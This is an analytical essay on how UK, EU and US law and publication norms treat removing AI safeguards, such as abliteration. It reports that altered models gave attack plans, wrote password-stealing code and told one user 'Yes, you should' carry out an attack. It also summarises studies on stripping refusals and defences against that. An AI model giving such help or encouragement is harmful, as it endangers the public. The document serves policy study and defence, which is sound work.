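British law already banned making, possessing and sharing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not ban models tailored to produce them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who take an ordinary image generator, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets such material removed from the internet, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before, and found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

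Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap for England and Wales by adding section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but most of its provisions come into force only on a date appointed by a minister. Section 72 was not in force by late August. The government has since brought other parts of the Act into force, including the pornography offences described in IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), so section 72 may now be in force too.

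Section 46A makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Prosecutors do not have to show that model weights are a program, a question that troubles copyright lawyers, because weights are plainly information in electronic form. A business that lets subscribers use a model made or adapted for that purpose without downloading it supplies a service.

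The definition of an abuse image covers photographs, computer-made pictures that look like photographs and, outside Scotland, some drawings and other non-photographic images. It does not cover text, so an altered language model that writes abusive stories falls outside the offence unless somebody adapted it to help produce images, for example to write instructions for an image generator.

### Purpose and knowledge

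The section does not expressly state what a defendant must have intended. For someone who makes or adapts a model, the phrase "for use for" implies most of the mental element, since it is hard to adapt something for a use without having that use in mind. The training data will often prove the purpose. A person who trains an image generator on thousands of abuse images cannot easily claim to have made it for something else.

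Liability for possession or supply depends on what the item was made for, so a person can commit the offence by keeping somebody else's model without ever running it. The possessor or supplier has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. English courts normally take "prove" to mean show that something is more likely than not, which is a heavier burden than raising a doubt.

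The law is less clear when a model has several purposes. The test in section 1201 in the United States is whether somebody designed a tool "primarily" for circumvention, but section 46A contains no such word. Suppose a hobbyist strips every restriction from an image generator, describes it as a tool for adult artists, and realises that a few users will make abuse images with it. An acquittal seems likely, because expecting misuse is not the same as adapting the model for it. If the hobbyist also announced the model on a forum for offenders, a jury could reasonably conclude that abuse images were one of its intended uses. The courts would have to decide whether one intended use among several is enough for a conviction.

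The government describes the offence more narrowly in its factsheet than the statute does. It says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to produce abuse images. The word "optimise" does not appear in section 46A, which is the text judges will apply. According to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), peers made late changes to the wording in March 2026, which the minister called minor drafting changes that did not affect the policy.

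### Penalties, defences and hosts

The maximum penalty is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offence covers acts by British nationals and companies abroad. A director who consents to or connives at a company's offence is also guilty.

There are few defences apart from ignorance. A person who received a generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, also have defences. Anyone else has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.

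This list does not include research, and the omission looks deliberate. Elsewhere in the same part of the Act, people who possess certain pornographic images, or written guidance on abuse, have a defence if they had a "legitimate reason", but Parliament gave no such defence to people who possess a generator. A university team that obtained one to build software for recognising its output could reasonably argue that it was preventing crime, but it would have to prove this at trial. The arrest could end careers even if the team were acquitted.

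Hosts have more protection. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes or blocks it once it finds out. The provision covers any service available over the internet, so Hugging Face should qualify. It doesn't require hosts to search for such models, but a credible report from the police or the IWF would give a host a strong reason to delete the file.

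Section 75, which was also not yet in force in August, extends an existing offence to cover written instructions for making artificial abuse images. Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning an item with advice on abusing children sexually. The original definition left out advice on making artificial abuse images, and by March 2023 the IWF had found a guide to making them with a mainstream image generator.

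Together, the generator and manual offences can cover three of the four kinds of release, but only where the release concerns child abuse images. An altered model is an illegal generator if somebody adapted it to make such images, and so is an automated tool if somebody wrote it to help produce models adapted in that way. A general paper on safeguard removal gives no advice about abuse images, so possessing it is lawful. A paper that explained how to make a particular image generator produce them could count as a manual, and its readers would need a legitimate reason for having it. A report that gives only refusal rates falls outside both offences.

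### Authorised testing

Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is legally risky because the test itself may produce one. The IWF (2025) complained that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating such an image. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were either barred from such testing or faced significant legal risk, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed.

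Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers may examine a technology to see whether it was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or whether it could produce such material. That covers a model seized from an offender and a new commercial model before release. The regulations can impose conditions, charge fees, allow ministers to suspend an authorisation, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

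UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* states that both Houses must approve the regulations. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised rigorous oversight and "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only after ministers have made the regulations and granted an authorisation.

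The IWF expected both child protection groups and AI developers to be able to test models. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. Her criticism is persuasive for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

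For independent researchers, the scheme is more restrictive than the American copyright exemptions. Anyone who meets the conditions of a US exemption may rely on it without asking permission, but a British tester needs a named authorisation that a minister can withdraw. Strict control is easier to justify for this testing than for most AI research, because the output is itself illegal and may depict a real child. The scheme would not suit research on whether altered models give bad legal advice.

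### A broader offence for fake intimate images

A companion offence uses a different test. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, bans making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images of people. A product counts as made, adapted or supplied "for use as" such a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. The defendant's own account of their purpose therefore matters less than how the product looks, including its name and advertising. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence. On 15 October the Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

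A defendant's main defence is to prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to make images without the subject's consent. This gives safeguards a legal value that they lack under section 46A. A person who removes an image model's refusal to undress real people, and then publishes the altered model, would find that defence very hard to prove. The original developer could point to the safety training that this person removed.

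But an open-weight developer cannot rely on that training alone. If the developer knew that users could remove the refusal in minutes, a prosecutor might ask why it had not also kept nude images out of the training data. The developer of a general image model will usually not need the defence, because a reasonable person would not regard the model as an undressing tool.

Section 112 lists the offences for which an authorised tester can receive a defence. The list includes creating a fake intimate image and possessing a child abuse image generator, but not section 99's offence of adapting a model to produce fake intimate images. An authorised tester who removed an image model's safeguards to measure the danger could therefore have a defence for creating the images but not for altering the model. Ministers can correct this through regulations.

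### How far a purpose test can stretch

Section 46A avoids some of the difficulties of a general ban on safeguard removal. It does not define a safeguard, so it also applies to a model that never had one. It does not cover a company whose harmless training accidentally weakens a model's refusals, since the company did not adapt the model for abuse. It places responsibility on the person who tailors or spreads the model, not on whoever released the original.

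These advantages depend on which harm the law targets. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to make child abuse images, and training a model on them is strong evidence of the model's purpose. But a hospital's security team may want a model adapted for breaking into networks, and a criminal could use the same file equally well. An offence of adapting a model "for use for" computer intrusion would therefore need a broad exception for defensive security work, and defendants would then argue about who qualified.

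Most altered language models are even harder to classify by purpose, because their makers removed refusals of all kinds. The typical abliterated Qwen model will help with a fraud, a crime novel or a poem about Taiwan. Britain has not had to decide whether an offence covering such models should require proof that the modifier intended a specific crime, or only that the alteration made some crime easier. The first test would miss nearly all of these models, and the second would cover nearly all of them, including those that researchers use.

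If an American legislature copied the possession offence, its ban on keeping a generator at home would face a First Amendment challenge. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that depict no real person. Gullon-Scott (2026) reports in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the judge who wrote the ruling invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. The ruling is narrow and does not protect people who supply generators.

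### The EU line for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly places duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. Since August 2025 providers have had to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

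Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how high that line is. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations:

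3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training all 405 billion parameters on a million tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly one five-millionth of the threshold. A modifier would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens to cross it. Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that, and methods that edit the weights directly can take less than even a short training run.

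A modifier who doesn't know how much computing went into training the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 operations, because the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23. The million-token run would still fall far below both thresholds.

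The criterion sensibly spares thousands of European companies that adapt open-weight models to their own documents or languages from heavy paperwork that would bring no benefit if they were treated as model developers. But the computing power used to modify a model doesn't measure how dangerous the result is. Removing refusals from a highly capable model could considerably increase its systemic risk with very little computing power. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could argue that such a change is significant anyway, and the EU Court of Justice would have the final word. Still, a modifier reading the guidelines today would reasonably conclude that they are not a provider.

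Even a modifier who became a provider under the EU's AI Act would mainly have to keep documentation. For an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification, so the modifier would document the changes and any new training data. The heavier duties to assess and reduce danger apply to models with systemic risk. The Act does not require a modified model to keep its refusals.

A business that builds a chatbot on an altered model has separate duties as the provider of an AI system, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Those duties apply to the finished product, whether or not the model ever had safeguards.

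### Research, open source and the original developer

The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A university researcher in Paris can therefore alter a model on a laboratory computer, measure its refusals and publish the results without becoming subject to the Act.

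The research exclusions may not cover the separate step of uploading the altered model, because strangers can then use the file for anything. But the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A researcher or hobbyist who posts a file for free has a fair argument that there was no commercial activity, unlike a business that sells subscriptions to altered models.

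Providers of open-source models are also exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data. To qualify, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. Apache 2.0 meets the licence requirement, but Llama's licences probably do not, because they limit use by large companies and restrict what the models can be used for. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, where tampering matters most.

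For those models, the AI Act puts the burden on the original developer. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attack, including attempts to train them away, and for developers to take account of how they release a model. Together, these commitments mean that the developer of a large open-weight model should not rely on refusals that anyone can remove. It should test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and either keep dangerous abilities out of the weights or not release the weights.

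OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show this in other ways. A developer that released its model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission proposed the main package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional agreement that postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems and added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban brings the EU closer to Britain's approach for image generators. The Commission's proposal did not change the test for modified general-purpose models.

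Of the four kinds of release, only an altered model can trigger the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and in practice it almost never will. Reports, papers and programs that edit weights are not models, even if people use the programs to alter many models. A host that only stores other people's files does not become their provider.

### What SB 1047 would have done

California nearly made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, which would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological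 weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

The same duty extended to what the bill called derivatives, which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified after training. The bill's definition of modification expressly included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse. Developers would have had to explain in a written safety plan how their tests dealt with such changes, and could not have released a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

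Under SB 1047, responsibility would have shifted only when someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The result would have counted as a new model, and whoever paid for the training would have become its developer. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the EU threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25, more than twice as high. Removing safeguards takes far less computation than either threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the altered copy under SB 1047, while the modifier usually has no duties under the EU guidelines.

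Supporters of this arrangement could point out that the developer is the last party able to prevent the harm, since it can decline to publish the weights. The modifier may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. Opponents, including Meta and many academic researchers, argued that no developer can foresee every change others might make, and that the bill would discourage open release. Legislators partly met this objection by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. They kept the duty of care for altered copies. That duty was reasonable for a change as predictable as the removal of refusals, but much harder to apply to a model that someone had given new dangerous knowledge.

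The bill would have imposed no duties on people who modified or hosted models, and it would not have restricted papers or tools. It would have affected safeguard removal only by influencing what developers chose to release. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost instead of how people used them.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

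California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and drops the category of derivatives. It too applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that follows its plan may release a model whose refusals are easy to remove.

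Altering a frontier model does not make someone a frontier developer, because the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The statute mentions altered weights only where it requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

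That provision seems to have been written for stolen weights, and it is hard to apply to released ones. A developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 has authorised people to modify the weights, so the provision might not cover a death caused by an altered copy. If the licence forbids removing safety measures, as Llama 4's does, the alteration is arguably unauthorised and the developer may have to report the death. A developer with a permissive licence would thus have less to report under this provision than one that tried to forbid the alteration.

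New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to test whether somebody could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law no longer includes that ban. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

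Both statutes impose duties only on the original developer, and only if it trains very large models. Neither applies to a report, paper, tool or altered model that anyone else publishes. The statutes may still help researchers, who can compare a developer's published account of its safeguards with how the model behaves without them.

### Bills in Congress and the states

No known American statute explicitly makes safeguard removal an offence. State legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, so an obscure one may well propose this, but SB 1047 is the best-known American bill to have mentioned safeguard removal.

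The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI, letting people sue over harm from defective products. A deployer that substantially modified a product could be held liable as its developer. A company that removed a model's refusals and then ran it as a public chatbot would be an obvious defendant. Someone who only uploaded the altered weights might not count as a deployer, and someone who only published a paper or a general-purpose tool would be even less likely to. The bill will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless both chambers pass it first.

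## Bird flu papers, exploit code and model hosts: whether to hold back publication

Current laws leave most decisions about publishing work that removes safeguards from AI models to researchers, conference organisers and hosts. Biologists and computer security researchers have faced similar decisions. In 2011 the US government asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on bird flu, but withdrew the request four months later. In 2021 GitHub removed code for breaking into Microsoft email servers, then adopted a policy that allows most such code.

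### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might pass between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*.

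US officials sent both drafts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. Its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), and promised a secure way to give the details to people who needed them for public health.

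Both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, although they were not required to. In January 2012 flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. A panel convened by the World Health Organization declined to support the redactions, MDedge reported.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised drafts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority now believed the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought knowing the mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in birds, and that secrecy would damage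 cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters concluded from the same data that Fouchier's virus seemed as lethal as the natural strain and could now spread through the air. Federal health officials accepted the majority's advice in April, The Scientist reported.

Both sides asked what a malicious reader could soon do with the paper. The board supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to the public, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. Even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any further details that would let someone build a virus both lethal and airborne.

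The secure channel that officials had promised in December still did not exist in March. NSABB said one was critically needed, but warned that it raised complex questions, many of them legal. Without a secure channel, the government could either let everyone read the methods or withhold them from the laboratories that tracked the virus.

The Dutch government had more power than the American board, because European export controls cover technology related to dangerous viruses. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, rejecting the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside because Fouchier's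 employer had already received the licence and had no remaining interest in the case. An American court would probably regard a similar requirement as a prior restraint, as the appeals panel in *Bernstein* did with the encryption export rules.

Safeguard removal is easier to repeat than the bird flu research. Even with the full paper, repeating Fouchier's experiments required trained virologists and a high-security laboratory. A reader of a paper on safeguard removal may need only a laptop, which makes publication riskier. But withholding the paper also achieves less, because other people have already published methods that work. The US government could put pressure on the two bird flu teams because it funded them, but it has no such leverage over a hobbyist who posts code on GitHub.

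### Exploit code for Microsoft Exchange

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency fixes for four flaws in Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. Hackers were already exploiting them. Eight days later Nguyen Jang, a security researcher in Vietnam, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws to take over a server. GitHub removed the code within hours, saying that attackers were exploiting a recently disclosed flaw.

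Microsoft owns GitHub, and critics suspected that the site was protecting its parent company, since it hosted many exploits for other companies' products. Supporters of the removal pointed out that tens of thousands of Exchange servers still lacked the fix. Their argument was reasonable, because every day of delay gave administrators time to install it. The argument would weaken once most of them had done so, because the code would then be much less dangerous.

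GitHub proposed new rules in April, revised them after security researchers objected that the draft was too vague, and adopted them on 4 June. The policy explicitly permits "dual-use" security material, which both attackers and defenders can use, including exploits and malware posted for research. It bans using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by having malware fetch its instructions from the site. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular item while an attack is under way, usually by requiring users to log in to see it. Removal is a last resort, and authors can appeal.

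A tool for removing safeguards fits the permission better than the exception. Someone downloads it once and runs it on their own computer, so GitHub plays no part in any later crime. Administrators would also have no fix to install while the tool was unavailable, so a temporary restriction would have no obvious end date.

### What conferences and hosts allow

AI research has no equivalent of the NSABB. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist on the safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restricted access, that they have put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review, but a paper can still be accepted if its author answers "no" and gives a good reason.

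In 2024 NeurIPS accepted "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", the paper on which much of abliteration is based. The paper acknowledged that its method made altering a model slightly easier, but argued that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since people already knew how to remove refusals by training a model further. That fairly described what specialists could do in 2024, but it did not anticipate that other people would turn the method into software for beginners.

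The USENIX Security Symposium, where Felten's team presented its watermark research in 2001, now requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their code and data, so a researcher who wants to withhold a removal tool has to justify that to the reviewers. Sharing is a sensible default for most security research, but reviewers should accept the risk of misuse as a justification when they can check the paper's findings without the tool. Conference rules don't affect people like Weidmann, who can publish software without review.

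Hosts have more influence over what the public can easily obtain. Hugging Face prohibits unlawful content, malware and non-consensual sexual content about real people, among other things. Neither it nor GitHub bans altered language models or removal tools as a class. NPR found thousands of models on Hugging Face openly labelled as abliterated, and noted that hosts can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That description covers a model further trained to write malware, but not a general-purpose model that has only had its refusals removed.

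Hugging Face has sometimes acted against individual models. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for racism, and let it post there automatically. Hugging Face first restricted the model and then disabled downloads. Its enforcement is less consistent when many people upload similar files. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. According to the news site 404 Media, users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) complained that language model developers and platforms often rely on licences and policies without any means of punishing violations.

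GitHub has gone furthest on fake images. Since 2024 it has prohibited projects designed to create non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation with synthetic media. Like Britain's new offences, this rule depends on the software's purpose, so it doesn't apply easily to general tools for removing safeguards.

A host could still leave altered models out of search results and recommendations, or require an account to download them, without deleting them. Because a few accounts supply most of the downloads, human moderators could realistically review those accounts. Like deletion, these measures would mainly deter casual users.

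### Willingness to answer and ability to do harm

The evidence that altered models are dangerous combines two questions: whether a model will answer a harmful request, and whether its answer lets someone do more damage than they could have done without it, which researchers call uplift. Removing safeguards makes models much more likely to answer harmful requests, and this effect is well documented. The effect on uplift depends on what information the model can provide, what the user already knows, and what other sources the user can consult.

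NCITE's demonstration to House members on 22 April 2026 tested only whether AI models would answer dangerous requests. According to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico article reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, members questioned American and foreign models whose names the organisers concealed. NCITE also reported asking two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The one with its safeguards intact refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Gabe Evans said that the models answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb.

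The article does not mention anyone checking the answers for accuracy or comparing them with a web search. The nuclear example shows why this matters, since the main obstacle to building such a bomb is obtaining the material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Some legislators did learn from the event that these models exist and are easy to get.

NCITE repeated the demonstration on 1 September. NCITE (2026) describes a congressional staffer who obtained a plan for an attack and then asked the model whether to carry it out. The model replied, "Yes, you should." This suggests a danger that comparing models with search engines would leave out. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worried more about models encouraging isolated users than about the information they gave. His concern is plausible, but neither demonstration measured whether such encouragement changes what people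 do.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a more systematic test. The London-based nonprofit put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, two of which had had their safeguards removed. It asked each question once, in English, without trying to trick the model. It also compared the answers with what someone could find through ordinary web searches, to try to measure uplift as well as whether the models would answer.

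About a third of responses gave help beyond what a web search would easily provide. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests, and in another 15 percent they refused at first but then supplied the content. The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. When the user claimed to be doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

The figures for the altered models come from only two models and, if the prompts were evenly divided, about 92 answers from each. They measure how often those models complied, not how much they helped. Most of the responses that gave uplift must have come from unaltered models, since two models out of 27 could not have produced a third of the total. A person who wants help with an attack can therefore often get it from an unaltered model, so removing safeguards makes less difference.

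Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum because the benchmark covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified and asked no follow-up questions. But no human participants tried to use the answers, and a novice may be unable to act on an answer even if it contains more detail than a web search. A controlled trial would be more informative. It could give people with similar skills a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and let some use an altered model, others the original model, and the rest only the internet.

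The organisation also counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI assisted terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The count covers any AI tool, and the organisation does not say in its announcement how many cases involved altered models. Evidence specific to altered models is mostly anecdotal. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to somebody planning scam calls. These reports show interest in altered models among people in extremist and criminal forums, but they do not show a completed crime that would have failed without one.

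A Palo Alto company that sells access to altered models provides some evidence of demand for them. The models run on the company's servers, so customers do not need powerful computers. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company was founded in 2025. It released its large new model, an altered version of GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on 31 August 2026, and press coverage brought the model wider attention a few days later, in September. The company presents the model as a tool for security testing. According to SC Media (2026), a co-founder said that defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly. SC Media also reports that the company offers customers an optional moderation layer but had no robust identity checks.

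A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models would still not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) describes a TechCrunch test in which the service agreed to write password-stealing code and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. Again, the test did not establish whether the pathogen advice was correct. The password code is more worrying, because a user can run code without understanding it.

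The strongest evidence that uplift is increasing comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. That result suggested an altered copy of Kimi K3 would give a skilled attacker little extra help. But a few weeks later Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to delay releasing its weights.

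Wright reports that Anthropic's researchers then removed GLM-5.3's safeguards with abliteration and other techniques, and found that it no longer refused the unethical requests they tried. Anthropic concluded that state and non-state actors would probably use such models to cause harm. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Wright argues in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) that fears about open weights are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to want independent tests of its prediction, but it does not make the prediction wrong.

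### How much risk does a publication add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines. An analyst first specifies the threat, such as a particular type of fraud by a particular type of criminal, and estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

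Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left some out. The evidence was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It was stronger for non-consensual intimate images, where open image models had clearly made abuse easier.

NTIA took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

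Federal policy has since become more favourable to open weights. The Trump administration revoked the executive order that had called for NTIA's report, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. In August 2026 the administration introduced voluntary government safety checks for new models from the largest American developers before release. Gizmodo reports that open-source models are exempt. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a check before release matters more when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

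The marginal-risk test also helps with publications about safeguard removal, but here the baseline includes the public weights and several publicly known ways of altering them. A new report that a model's refusals are easy to remove adds almost no risk, and a paper describing a variation on a known method adds little. The first tool that lets beginners do what previously took an expert adds much more. So does the first altered copy of a model with unusually strong hacking skills, though a tenth copy of the same model adds very little.

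If everyone reasons this way and compares their own publication only with what came just before it, each can correctly claim to add almost nothing while the total risk rises considerably. Hosts and governments should therefore also compare the present risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date. Individual authors should still compare their work with the current state of the art, because withholding a paper cannot undo what others have published.

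### The case for holding back and the case for publishing

The best argument for holding back publication is that a mistaken release can't be undone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says this about released weights, and it is equally true of an altered copy. In the Exchange dispute, the published exploit code became less useful each time someone installed the fix. No fix has that effect on an altered model, which will still answer the same questions in ten years, although better models may make it obsolete and society may improve its defences.

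Automation strengthens this argument, because an automated tool may also work on future models. Researchers cannot judge the danger of such a tool when they publish it, since that depends partly on which models companies release later.

Supporters of openness reply that claims about safety need hostile testing. In September 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced a defence that developers can apply to a model before release. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports that it cut the success rate of a standard removal method on Llama 3 from 85 to 1.8 percent. Against an automated public tool, the rate fell from 88.7 to 18 percent. The second result suggests that nearly one attempt in five with free software would still succeed, a weakness the first result does not show. The researchers could find it because the tool was available to them.

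These are the inventors' own measurements, so independent teams need to repeat them. That requires detailed methods and usually working code. But the code does not have to be public, so this argument supports sharing with researchers more strongly than sharing with everyone.

Supporters also argue that other people will rediscover anything an author withholds. This is convincing for safeguard removal in general, since researchers have found several ways to do it, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, states that people can get around the safeguards of models they run themselves. It is less convincing for a specific method that defeats a new defence, since others might take months to rediscover it.

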